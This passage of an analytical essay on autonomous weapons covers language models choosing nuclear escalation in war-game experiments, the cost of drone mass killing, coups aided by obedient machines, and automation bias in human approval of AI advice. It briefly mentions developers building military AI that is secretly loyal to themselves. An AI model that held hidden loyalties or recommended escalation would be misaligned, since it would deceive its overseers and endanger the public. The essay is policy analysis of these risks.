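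GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, so testing different models cannot fully explain the difference in results. Repetition explains part of it, because Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28% of games that long. That is far below 64%, so the setting must have mattered too. Payne's models faced an opponent that was also escalating, and every game had a winner and a loser, while Jensen and colleagues asked for a single decision. People may also take more risks in a game than in a real crisis, and neither experiment included human players for comparison.

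For a government seeking advice from a model, the inconsistency Jensen and colleagues found may matter more than the averages. All five answers to the same question agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of those prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers asking the same model the same question could therefore bring their commander conflicting recommendations.

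None of these models was choosing targets for a drone, so the results are weak evidence about whether an autonomous weapon would start a fight. They are more relevant to decision-support systems. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI will mainly affect how people think about escalation and will not make the decision to launch. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed countries have said in some form that humans will keep control of that decision, though a leader who keeps control may still be choosing from a list of options that a model wrote.

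### Fifty thousand soldiers and a billion deaths

Aguirre's main argument is that even a tiny rise in the chance of nuclear war would outweigh all the soldiers that automation could save. It uses expected deaths, the number of people an event would kill multiplied by its probability. If autonomous weapons spare S soldiers but raise the probability of a nuclear war by ΔP, and that war would kill N people, they cost more lives than they save when

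ΔP × N > S

With 50,000 soldiers spared and 1 billion people at risk, the break-even increase in the probability of war is 50,000 / 1,000,000,000, or 0.005 percentage points, such as a rise from 1% to 1.005%.

Aguirre estimated that a large nuclear war would kill between 1 and 7 billion people in its first year, and cited estimates of 0.5% to 20% for its likelihood over the next few decades. Raising that likelihood by a tenth, for example from 5% to 5.5%, would add between about 500,000 and 150 million expected deaths. Aguirre thought automation would spare tens of thousands of soldiers at most. That seems too low, since the Iran–Iraq War of the 1980s probably killed several hundred thousand. But even if automation spared 500,000 soldiers, a rise of only 0.05 percentage points in the likelihood of a large nuclear war would be enough to offset the lives saved.

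The arithmetic is correct, but it also applies to reductions in risk. If autonomous weapons lowered the chance of nuclear war by 0.005 percentage points, they would save another 50,000 lives in expectation. Nobody can measure the chance of nuclear war that precisely, so the conclusion depends on whether the weapons raise or lower it.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate what decides the direction of the effect. Suppose we expect one armed clash between nuclear powers in a given period, such a clash has a 5% chance of becoming a war, and that war has a 5% chance of going nuclear and killing a billion people.

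| Effect of autonomous weapons | Expected clashes | Chance that a clash becomes a war | Chance of nuclear war | Change in expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5% | 0.25% | 0 |
| More clashes | 1.5 | 5% | 0.375% | +1,250,000 |
| More clashes, but easier to forgive | 1.5 | 2.5% | 0.19% | −625,000 |
| More clashes, and too fast to stop | 1.5 | 7.5% | 0.56% | +3,125,000 |

Each change is much larger than the 50,000 soldiers. In the third row, the weapons cause 50% more clashes but still make the world safer, because lost machines are easier to forgive than lost soldiers. Lin-Greenberg's evidence makes that row believable for a single reconnaissance drone over a disputed border. The last row is more believable for two large fleets that return fire automatically, especially if they include sailors or pilots. No comparable body of real cases exists for that situation, only RAND's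 game and the reasoning about reply factors.

Fast reactions might also prevent some wars. A country that plans a surprise attack counts on the other side to respond slowly, and an automated defence removes that advantage. This is a good argument for weapons that shoot down incoming missiles. It is weaker for weapons that strike back at the attacker's territory, since a false alarm could start the war they were supposed to deter.

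The last step, from conventional war to nuclear war, depends less on the drones themselves. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on nuclear stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capability, a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A country that is sure of this ability can wait before launching, which gives someone the chance to recognise a false alarm, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. Losing a hundred drones near a disputed island would give such a country no military reason to launch. If the enemy's autonomous craft could track its missile submarines, however, it might fear that waiting would leave it unable to retaliate, even if those craft had never fired.

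## Harm from weapons that work as intended

Some people want to kill civilians. Unlike a software fault, a mistaken strike on a school or an accidental war, those deaths would be intended, so the error rate does not measure that danger.

Accuracy spares civilians only when the weapon's user wants to spare them. Suppose a general sends one autonomous weapon to kill each of the 5,000 people in a town. If half the weapons fail, 2,500 people survive. If engineers fix every fault, all 5,000 die. The engineers would measure an error rate of zero, because every weapon hit its intended target. A lawyer would call all 5,000 attacks wrongful, and no improvement to the weapons can reduce that number.

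Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, came to think that campaigners had made "a strategic mistake" by concentrating on accidents. Russell (2022) recalls a 2013 letter in which Human Rights Watch worried that killer robots might shoot children playing with toy guns. American and British diplomats could answer that better targeting would protect civilians. Russell objects that this answer assumes people will use autonomous weapons much as armies now use drones. If different people use them more often, against different targets and for different purposes, many more civilians could die.

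The closest reported case is from Libya in 2020, where Turkish-made Kargu drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters, according to a UN report that Russell quotes. Russell considered this a deliberate violation of the law of war, but that is doubtful because fighters who retreat without surrendering generally remain lawful targets. Whether the drones were autonomous is also disputed. Russell told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that Turkey's ambassador had denied that the Kargu was ever autonomous, although it was originally advertised as able to attack people autonomously.

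### Mass killing without many killers

A massacre with guns takes a lot of people. Somebody has to recruit them, arm them and keep them at it, and any of them may refuse, desert or talk. If P people take part and each kills k others, the death toll is P × k. With autonomous weapons, the main limit is money:

D = M × s / u

Here D is the number of deaths, M is the budget, u is the cost of making and delivering one weapon, and s is the share of weapons that kill someone. The formula no longer includes the number of people willing to kill, because one person could in principle send all the weapons.

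Russell and Aguirre call cheap anti-personnel drones weapons of mass destruction. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Aguirre defines such a weapon as one that lets a single person directly cause many deaths with very little support. Some other definitions require the weapon to be indiscriminate, which would exclude a drone that kills only the people on a list. Aguirre replies that a biological weapon that harmed only some people would surely still count.

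Aguirre estimated that killing people with drones would cost about $400 per death, assuming that mass production lowers the price of each drone to $100, that delivery doubles this, and that half the drones kill someone. At that rate, 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million, which is within the range Aguirre gives for a single nuclear warhead. Weaver (2017), in *'Slaughterbots' and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems*, separately guessed that each drone would cost about $200 to make, which would double the cost per death to $800 under Aguirre's other assumptions.

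The 50% success rate is the weakest part of the estimate, because nobody has tested it and it would probably fall during an attack as people took shelter. Figures from Ukraine suggest a higher cost per death. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety who thinks the danger is close, puts the price of a small attack drone at about $500 and reports that 75% of some types never reach their targets. If delivery again doubles the price and every drone that arrives kills one person, each death costs $4,000, and $40 million buys 10,000 deaths. That is a tenth of Aguirre's figure, but more than three times the death toll of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

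Russell also thinks governments would find these weapons easier to use than nuclear ones. A swarm could kill only the members of one ethnic group, or only the men of fighting age, without destroying the city. A war could grow from ten deaths to 100,000 without anyone crossing an obvious threshold. Aguirre acknowledges that the same selectivity would let a more responsible user spare children and the wounded, but expects it to ease the moral qualms that now discourage mass killing.

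The United States has given up a weapon of this kind before. In 1966, American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson that biological weapons, once perfected, would become cheap and widespread. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, convinced that they would ultimately make the United States less safe. Russell thinks the same reasoning should appeal to the Pentagon, since a cheap weapon of mass destruction helps weak countries and armed groups more than it helps a superpower.

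### The dispute over *Slaughterbots*

In 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which unknown attackers use tiny drones to kill politicians and students. By the end of 2018 it had more than 70 million views, according to *Drone Swarms*.

Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's 2012 directive, published a rebuttal within weeks. It called the film "very much science fiction", according to an excerpt from CNAS (2017), the think tank where Scharre works. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions to which Scharre objected:

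- Governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- There are no effective defences against them.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists are capable of large, coordinated attacks.

Russell and several co-authors replied point by point. In a final response, which CNAS (2018) excerpted, Scharre observed that the two sides agreed about what was technically feasible. They disagreed as much about politics and how institutions react to technology as about engineering. The war in Ukraine has since provided some evidence on these questions.

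Mass production looks much more likely than it did in 2017. Both sides in Ukraine use small drones in very large numbers, and Choussat attributes 80% of the war's casualties to drones. Their makers designed them to hit soldiers and vehicles, so Scharre may still be right that governments won't produce drones for mass killing. But a government with a large stock of anti-personnel drones could use them against civilians, whatever it bought them for.

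The war in Ukraine has not shown that one person can do the killing alone. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the front lines had tens of thousands of drones, but that people controlled most of them remotely and the drones did not really cooperate. Scharre expected true swarms to arrive over the next several decades. Choussat says drones still need pilots because it is hard to tell friends from enemies on a battlefield full of camouflage and decoys. An attacker who didn't care about telling them apart could use much simpler software.

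The number of pilots per drone is already falling. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports that Ukraine regularly uses small swarms that coordinate their attacks under a single pilot, who decides on the use of lethal force in advance. If one pilot can direct ten drones, an attack by 10,000 drones takes 1,000 pilots instead of 10,000. Someone planning a massacre would still have to recruit all 1,000, and any of them could warn somebody.

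Terrorists would have more trouble than governments getting enough drones. The $40 million attack that Aguirre described would need 200,000 of them. Scharre (2018), in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, thought nothing could keep the basic technology from terrorists, since anyone determined could turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. In early 2018, 13 homemade drones attacked a Russian air base in Syria. Scharre expected larger and more autonomous attacks to follow, but not on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction.

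Russell argues that terrorists wouldn't have to make the drones themselves if governments made them. About 100 million Kalashnikov rifles are in non-government hands, and Russell expects cheap autonomous weapons to spread in the same way. A treaty couldn't stop the software from spreading, but it could stop factories from producing the weapons by the million. A commenter on Aguirre's article objected that it was unrealistic to expect an army to build drones for mass murder and then lose them to terrorists. Aguirre agreed that small states were a far greater risk than terrorist groups, but pointed out that states' weapons sometimes end up with such groups.

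The evidence from Ukraine on defences against drones is mixed. Scharre wrote that something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the drones in the film, and Ukraine has since hung nets over miles of road. Defences evidently stop many drones, but those that get through still cause most of the deaths. Jamming has been the most important defence so far, but a fully autonomous drone may not need the pilot link or satellite navigation that jamming disrupts.

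Protecting a city is a different problem from protecting an army. Weaver pointed out that a city can't fill its streets with lasers and gunfire, so it needs defences that are cheap and unlikely to hurt bystanders. But most people in a city are indoors at any given time, and they would soon warn each other of an attack. A comment on *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology* adds that an attacker would first have to get a huge number of drones past air defences or border checks. Aguirre replied to similar objections that even if such measures worked, they would be a heavy burden to accept in order to allow the weapons.

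At Aguirre's prices, $40 million buys 200,000 drones. To keep the death toll below 1,000, defenders would have to prevent more than 99.5% of them from killing anyone. A failure rate of 75%, like the one Choussat reports, would still mean 50,000 deaths. If each drone cost $4,000 instead of $200, the same budget and failure rate would mean 2,500 deaths. Anything that makes the drones more expensive, including a ban on mass production, would therefore reduce the death toll.

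One possible ban would cover only small weapons. In late 2019, supporters and opponents of a treaty met at the home of the physicist Max Tegmark and discussed a minimum size for anti-personnel weapons. Their model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. A size limit would outlaw the drones best suited to mass killing but allow the major powers to keep their autonomous submarines and aircraft. Russell considered this better than nothing, but feared that manufacturers would keep pushing against the limit and that a black market would emerge.

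The mass-destruction claim is plausible for a state with factories, but much less so for a terrorist group. A state that wants to massacre people already has bombs and artillery, but it may not have enough people willing to use them.

### When soldiers refuse

Soldiers and police sometimes refuse to fire on their own people. During the revolutions in Armenia and Sudan that began in 2018, some members of the armed forces broke away from the government and helped the protesters. But soldiers who can disobey a tyrant can also bring down an elected president. In 2019, Bolivia's army and police pushed President Evo Morales to resign, and Bolivians still disagree about whether that was a coup.

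The possibility that soldiers and police will refuse orders restrains governments even when nobody refuses. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that a government can't do too much harm to its forces or their communities, because those forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Citizens can also threaten revolution as a last resort. Machines that watch the population and follow every order would weaken both restraints.

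Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how military AI could help someone seize power without malfunctioning. A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey presidential orders. In a crisis, the army might deploy them without deciding how they should respond to illegal orders. The AI's developers could also make it secretly loyal to themselves, or someone could hack many weapons at once.

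A partly automated army could be enough for a coup. Coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Suppose a president needs ten of an army's 100 battalions to seize the capital, and each has an independent 3% chance of following the illegal order. The chance that at least ten obey is less than one in 1,000. If ten of the battalions consist of machines that always obey the president, the chance is 100%. Real battalions don't decide independently. Officers watch what other units do, and many will join a coup that looks certain to succeed, so ten machine battalions could bring many human ones with them.

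Forethought was describing robots that can fully replace soldiers and AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development. Ordinary repression may need much less. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems under different kinds of government and found that the features that help authoritarian rule do not necessarily depend on accurate or advanced AI. These features include too much trust in automation, the combination of large amounts of personal data, and gaps in oversight.

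Accurate AI weapons can also help a ruler suppress protests. If soldiers fire into a crowd and kill 200 people, the outrage may bring more people onto the streets. If drones kill only the 20 organisers, the protests may end. Measured by civilian deaths alone, as in premise 1 of the bounded-harm argument, the drones would be an improvement.

Some people who defend autonomous weapons share this worry. They expect the weapons to do more good than harm overall, but they think the debate should focus less on accidents and more on who would control the weapons in a domestic power struggle. They consider that question more important and more neglected.

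### Would obedient machines be worse than soldiers?

The same defenders still doubt that machines would lead to more massacres. Soldiers commit many atrocities that nobody ordered, and the survey of American troops in Iraq showed that even a professional army has members who mistreat civilians. Machines have no desire for revenge and would not rape anyone. In some ethnic conflicts, soldiers or police have attacked a minority against the government's wishes. A government that wanted to protect that minority might do better with machines.

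Another argument is that refusals did little to stop the worst mass killings of the twentieth century. The people who carried out the Holocaust and Stalin's purges seldom seem to have objected, so replacing them with machines might have changed little. This is a serious point, but it relies on a biased sample, because massacres that rulers never ordered for fear of refusal leave little trace in the historical record.

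Frequent obedience in past massacres is weak evidence that the risk of refusal prevented few others, because rulers who expect their troops to refuse may never give the order. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 rulers would like to massacre their opponents. Eighty never give the order because they expect refusal, and troops obey 19 of the other 20. A historian who studied only those 20 orders would find 95% obedience and miss the 80 massacres that the risk of refusal prevented. With obedient machines, the number of massacres could rise from 19 toward 100, although some of the 80 rulers would still hold back for fear of foreign governments or a wider revolt.

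Automation could also make some governments easier to overthrow. An army that replaces gun crews with automatic air defences has fewer soldiers to protect the presidential palace from a crowd, and air-defence guns can't do that job. In past insurgencies, armies that relied heavily on vehicles tended to do worse, perhaps because they alienated the population, and robots could have the same effect. These arguments apply better to today's specialised weapons than to the robot soldiers Forethought had in mind, which could guard a palace as well as human soldiers can.

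Making a government harder to overthrow is not always bad. Many rebellions have made things worse, and more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Autonomous weapons that followed the constitution instead of their officers' orders could have stopped some of those coups. But for political reasons, democracies are less likely than dictatorships to use such weapons at home, so most of the extra security would probably go to bad governments.

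### Weapons that reject unlawful orders

Engineers could try to reduce the danger of obedient weapons by building ones that refuse some orders. Forethought recommends training military AI to follow the law and to refuse orders to break it. More tentatively, it suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any domestic rebellion. A weapon that reliably followed such a rule could be better than a frightened conscript, who may obey an illegal order to avoid punishment.

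The ban on firing at citizens is the easier rule to apply, because it doesn't require the weapon to interpret the law. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may each claim to be acting legally, and a leader could use AI to write a convincing justification for an illegal order. Some massacres may also be legal under the laws of the government that orders them.

Aguirre describes a more basic dilemma. A weapon that can disobey its commander might do so when the commander is right, but one that can't disobey removes a barrier to terrible orders. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that armies will probably worry more about disobedience. Forethought noted in 2025 that military AI was designed only to follow instructions, and that human operators were responsible for obeying the law.

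Another safeguard is to divide control among several people. Suppose a large group of weapons acts only if five officials approve, and each has an independent 20% chance of approving a massacre. The chance that all five approve is about one in 3,000. This restores some of the protection that soldiers' consciences provided, but five officials are far easier to replace than an army. If the ruler can dismiss anyone who refuses, all five posts will soon be held by people who approve. Forethought also recommends buying weapons from several suppliers, so that no single developer's secret loyalty controls them all, and fitting off-switches that work independently of the AI.

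These safeguards are least likely where people most need them, because a ruler who plans to use the weapons on protesters won't ask for a version that refuses. Pressure to adopt them would have to come from outside the country. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country might do best to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons, because even an adversary's soldiers can disobey orders, as people sometimes did in the history of nuclear weapons. Such an agreement would also protect the adversary's own citizens, as long as it covered the police as well as the army.

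## What changes when no human decides on the individual attack

Soldiers may refuse to carry out a massacre, which is one reason to keep people in control of weapons. Two other objections to removing human judgement apply even when an army is trying to obey the law. The first is that people are likely to make better decisions than machines because they notice context, show restraint and doubt their instruments. The second is that letting a machine choose whom to kill is wrong even if it chooses better than a soldier would. Better machines would weaken the first objection, but not necessarily the second.

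### Petrov and the girl on the mountain

On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker where the Soviet military used satellites to watch for signs of a nuclear attack. The computers reported an incoming American missile, then four more. Petrov's job was to alert his superiors, but he decided it was a false alarm. As Sweeney recounts in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (2022), he reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. The satellite had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile launches.

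Petrov's main reason can be turned into a calculation. Suppose a false alarm was ten times as likely as a real attack that night, and that about five missiles would appear in half of all false alarms but in only one real attack in 100. The odds that the alarm was false would then be 10 × 0.5 / 0.01, or 500 to 1. A program could do the same calculation, but only if its designers had included information about how countries start wars. Petrov could use that knowledge without anyone having foreseen the need for it.

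But Petrov is weak evidence about people in general. Thirty years later he was still convinced that any of his fellow officers would have reported an attack. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, made the opposite mistake of disbelieving a correct system, and shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's combat system had identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress, according to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

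A human check may be worth keeping even if people make worse decisions than the machine on average, as long as their rare corrections prevent the worst mistakes. It also depends on how dangerous it is to wait. A country that can still retaliate after a nuclear strike loses relatively little by spending 20 minutes questioning an alarm, but a warship may sink if its crew hesitates for one minute.

Scharre, a former Army Ranger, described a different kind of judgement in a 2018 Carnegie Council talk, *Army of None*. His sniper team was on a mountaintop in Afghanistan when a girl of five or six walked around them with a couple of goats. She was reporting their position by radio, and Taliban fighters arrived soon after she left. In Scharre's view, the law of war would have allowed the team to shoot her because she was scouting for the enemy, but nobody suggested it. Scharre said a machine programmed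 only to follow the law would have killed her.

Her death would not be a mistake under an error rate based on the law, or civilian harm under premise 1 of the bounded-harm argument. We could widen the definition of an error to include any attack that a decent commander would forbid. Engineers could then program the weapon never to attack anyone who looks like a child, and we would again ask how often it gets this wrong. But somebody has to think of each rule in advance, and a rule about children would not protect a grandfather whom the Taliban had forced to carry the radio.

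The Rangers also had more choices than a small attack drone, which can only attack or leave. They later discussed catching the next civilian they saw and searching that person for a radio. But as Arkin argued, a machine can show the kind of restraint that put the Rangers' lives at risk, because it doesn't have to protect itself.

The law professor Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased, and Heller thinks machines will eventually follow the law of war better than they do. He points out that much of the work of telling combatants from civilians is recognising uniforms, which doesn't require understanding anyone's intentions. As evidence that machines can do this, he cites a program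 that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothes, with about 95% accuracy.

Heller is right about soldiers' weaknesses, but a machine's success at recognising clothes in catalogue photographs is poor evidence that it could recognise muddy uniforms in smoke. Showing that a particular machine is better than soldiers also requires comparing their error rates, not just pointing to human weaknesses. Tests could therefore in principle settle the disagreement between Heller and the critics who rely on human judgement.

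### Sparrow's argument from responsibility

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that we would normally call a war crime. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A country can fight a war justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The weapon's designers cannot, because they built it to make choices of its own.
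3. The officer who sent it cannot, because that officer did not control what it chose.
4. The machine cannot, because there is no way to punish it.
5. Using such weapons in war is therefore unethical.

Sparrow recognized that an army could declare the officer responsible, but he objected that the officer would sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, 2017).

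Defenders of the weapons usually attack premise 3 by pointing out that commanders already answer for subordinates, who have far more freedom than any machine. Commanders don't control every shot their soldiers fire, but they have to train the soldiers, give them lawful orders and act when they commit crimes. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the chain of command can also settle who is responsible for robots.

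This is a good reply when the risk is known. A commander who sends 100 weapons that each have a 5% chance of attacking the wrong target can expect about five wrong attacks, even without knowing which ones they will be. It is fair to blame a commander who accepts that risk without good reason. The comparison with subordinates works less well when a weapon does something that no test had suggested. If a soldier murders a prisoner without warning, the soldier is guilty even though the commander may be innocent, but if a machine does it, there may be nobody to blame.

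However, the same can happen with ordinary weapons. A missile with a hidden manufacturing defect may kill a family through nobody's fault, and few people conclude that using missiles is unethical. Premise 1 therefore seems too strong. A weaker version would require someone to be responsible for deciding that the weapon was safe enough to use in that place. An army could meet this requirement by naming that person before the attack and keeping the test results they relied on.

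*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* makes a more basic objection, that Sparrow's argument rests on an incoherent idea. If the weapon really makes decisions, it is hard to see why it can't be responsible for them, and if it doesn't, it is a tool and its users are responsible. Heller similarly says that such weapons only carry out rules that people programmed. That is true of a gun that fires at anything above a certain speed, but less convincing for a classifier trained on thousands of images, because nobody wrote its rule for what counts as a tank and its makers may not know that rule.

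Better accuracy reduces the number of deaths for which nobody is responsible, but it does not remove Sparrow's objection. Engineers tend to fix the predictable mistakes first, so the mistakes that remain are more likely to be ones nobody foresaw.

### Heyns and Asaro on dignity

Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that killing a person is so grave that a human should "decide afresh" each time. In his view, a machine cannot do this because it has no morality and cannot die, so if a machine picks the target, nobody has considered whether this particular person should die. Heyns concluded that the machine treats its victim as an object, even if it is more accurate than a human. The philosopher Peter Asaro has similarly argued that each killing deserves human attention, and that an automated process cannot supply the judgement that justice requires.

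Unlike Sparrow's argument, this one applies to every killing, including the lawful killing of an enemy soldier. Many people seem to share the intuition. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, analysed a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. People who objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions supported that use less, but their objection was only weakly related to their views of military AI in general.

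Heller replies that the argument would condemn much of modern war. Since the early 1960s, navies have had a torpedo that attacks any submarine it finds within range. Soldiers fire barrages into areas where they can't see anyone, and a bomber crew at 25,000 feet knows nothing about the people below. Even soldiers who can see the enemy are mostly trying to survive, so they seldom reflect on the value of the lives they take. Victims usually can't tell whether a person or a program aimed the weapon, and some might prefer a machine because it doesn't hate them.

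These examples show that anyone who accepts the dignity argument must also object to some ordinary methods of war, but they don't refute the argument. Someone could accept that bombing strangers from a great height also violates their dignity. Anti-personnel mines kill without anyone choosing the victim, and most countries have banned them, though mainly because of the civilians they maim.

Sparrow later moved closer to Heyns, arguing in *Robots and respect* (2016) that autonomous weapons, unlike accepted weapons, fail to show respect for the enemy. A reply, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), called this difference illusory. Heller notes that Sparrow had himself allowed that a robot might be just a tool one person uses to try to kill another.

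### A machine that kills half as many civilians

To test how strong these moral objections are, suppose an army has proved that a machine kills half as many civilians as the best soldiers in the same battles. In a campaign that kills 1,000 enemy fighters either way, the soldiers kill 100 civilians and the machine kills 50.

The objection about outcomes has now lost most of its force. The machine may still kill a few people whom a soldier would have spared, like the girl with the radio, but it spares a larger number whom soldiers would have killed. Someone who rejects the machine on Sparrow's original grounds has to accept 50 more deaths so that there is somebody to blame for all 100. Sparrow himself says, in a passage Heller quotes, that killing fewer noncombatants would establish "a strong consequentialist case" for the weapons, whatever the other ethical concerns. Heyns even suggested in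 2013 that there might be an obligation to use machines if they could follow the law of war better than humans.

The dignity argument does better than it first seems, because it also covers the fighters. Suppose that dying at the hands of a machine is worse than dying at the hands of a soldier by some fraction x, and that fighters' deaths count as much as civilians'. The machine is then the worse choice if

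1,050 × (1 + x) > 1,100, so x > 4.8%

If only the civilians counted, x would have to exceed 100%. So the case for using human soldiers depends on whether a small indignity to each of 1,000 fighters, who will die either way, can outweigh the lives of 50 civilians. Some supporters of the dignity argument would refuse to weigh the two, and as Heller says, there is no way to rebut someone who starts from that premise.

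But the people whose dignity is at stake might well choose machines. If soldiers would kill one in 100 people in a village and machines would kill one in 200, nearly every parent there would want the machines. Using soldiers instead would not seem to show those parents more respect. In a case this clear, the moral objections are better reasons for strict conditions, such as a named commander who is accountable for the weapon, than for accepting twice as many civilian deaths.

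This example gives defenders of the weapons only limited support, because it assumes what is hardest to establish. The proof covers only lawful orders, and only places and enemies like those in the tests. The example also assumes that the war would happen with or without the weapons. Yet Heller considers the most persuasive objection to be the risk that they make wars easier to start. If the weapons doubled the number of wars, the whole gain in civilian lives would be lost.

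### Does the person who approves the attack add anything?

Having a human approve every attack, which many people would require to avoid this choice, is a much weaker safeguard if the human nearly always agrees. Schneider described to Horowitz how this can happen with a coding assistant that kept asking for permission. After approving one request after another, Schneider found a setting that accepted everything automatically. It had been "totally fine so far", so there seemed to be no reason to go back to approving each request.

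Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people use such advice in a military task. They showed 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of aircraft and asked whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, participants did ten test rounds, with either 7 or 10 seconds to look at the picture. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion they believed came from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the suggestion was right.

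People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for those with the least background in AI, rose to 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence about what AI can do among people who know a little about it.

These rates measure how often participants changed an answer, however, and changing a wrong answer to a right one isn't bias. Participants also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

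In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where careful participants could see the right answer for themselves, the cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice from the AI:

| | Cadets | Public |
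|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The last two rows, which include advice from human analysts, are the most encouraging part of the result because the cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, while the public hardly did. West Point's training may explain this, but the study can't establish that, because the cadets were also better at the task, they took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the average military (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*,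 2026).

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that too little trust was more common than too much. That figure is harder to interpret because it seems to include rounds in which people already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The number of trials they analysed is almost exactly the number of easier rounds with AI advice.

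A smaller experiment came closer to Petrov's situation. For an undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao put 113 people through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they saw 25 warning signs and had under two minutes to decide whether to launch a nuclear first strike. In the last crisis, the signs did not look alarming, but the AI adviser estimated a 67% chance of a North Korean attack and recommended launching.

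Of the people whose adviser had been reliable until then, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those who had no adviser. Among people who had seen the adviser make one obvious mistake in an earlier crisis, only 9.1% launched. The groups were small (the 31.4% is probably 11 people out of 35), and most participants had no relevant expertise. No group had a human adviser, who might have been just as persuasive. Still, a single staged failure is easy to add to training, and it seems to have worked.

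Tao's result also suggests that a reliable machine can make its human supervisor less useful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If software proposes N attacks with an error rate of q, and the officer catches a share d of the errors, the number of wrongful attacks is

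N × q × (1 − d)

If a system proposes 1,000 attacks with an error rate of 10%, and an officer catches 60% of the errors, 40 wrongful attacks go ahead. If engineers halve the error rate to 5%, and the officer relaxes and catches only 20% of the errors, 40 wrongful attacks still go ahead.

An army could measure d by planting known mistakes in the target list and removing them before any attack. If officers approve 95 of 100 planted schools and farms, their review stops very few mistakes. The moral arguments depend on d too. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name, as one reportedly did in Gaza, has hardly considered whether that person should die. Blaming the officer for the result also comes close to what Sparrow thought unfair, punishing someone who had little real control. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of such hasty reviews were probably wrong, and attribute the way Israel used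 Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If they are right, commanders made the important human decision before any officer reviewed a name.

### Why dashboards worry Horowitz more than drones

Horowitz has reason to worry about senior leaders who trust AI too much. Bad advice to a commander can misdirect many weapons at once, and leaders may lack the procedures and training that protect troops from automation bias. The answers to a commander's questions are also harder to check. The cadets could compare an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide, but no guide shows whether to attack a port or wait a week, and if the attack goes badly, the commander may never learn whether waiting would have been better. Without clear failures like the one Tao staged, trust can keep growing whether or not the software is reliable. A general who has used a chatbot and sat through a few briefings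 may also be near the top of Horowitz and Kahn's curve, knowing enough to feel confident but too little to spot a bad answer.

So far this worry is based mostly on reasoning. Kahn and colleagues list mid-career and late-career officers among the groups researchers should test next. Long experience could make generals more sceptical than cadets, and Horowitz (2026) thinks automation bias may decline as people gain experience with AI. Kahn and colleagues add that an army can also make its staff rely too much on software by ordering them to, in which case training individuals to be sceptical won't help much.

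General scepticism about Maven would not have been enough at Minab either. The staff who reportedly relied on the software to catch outdated intelligence should have trusted it less, but commanders also bypassed alerts that they should have trusted.
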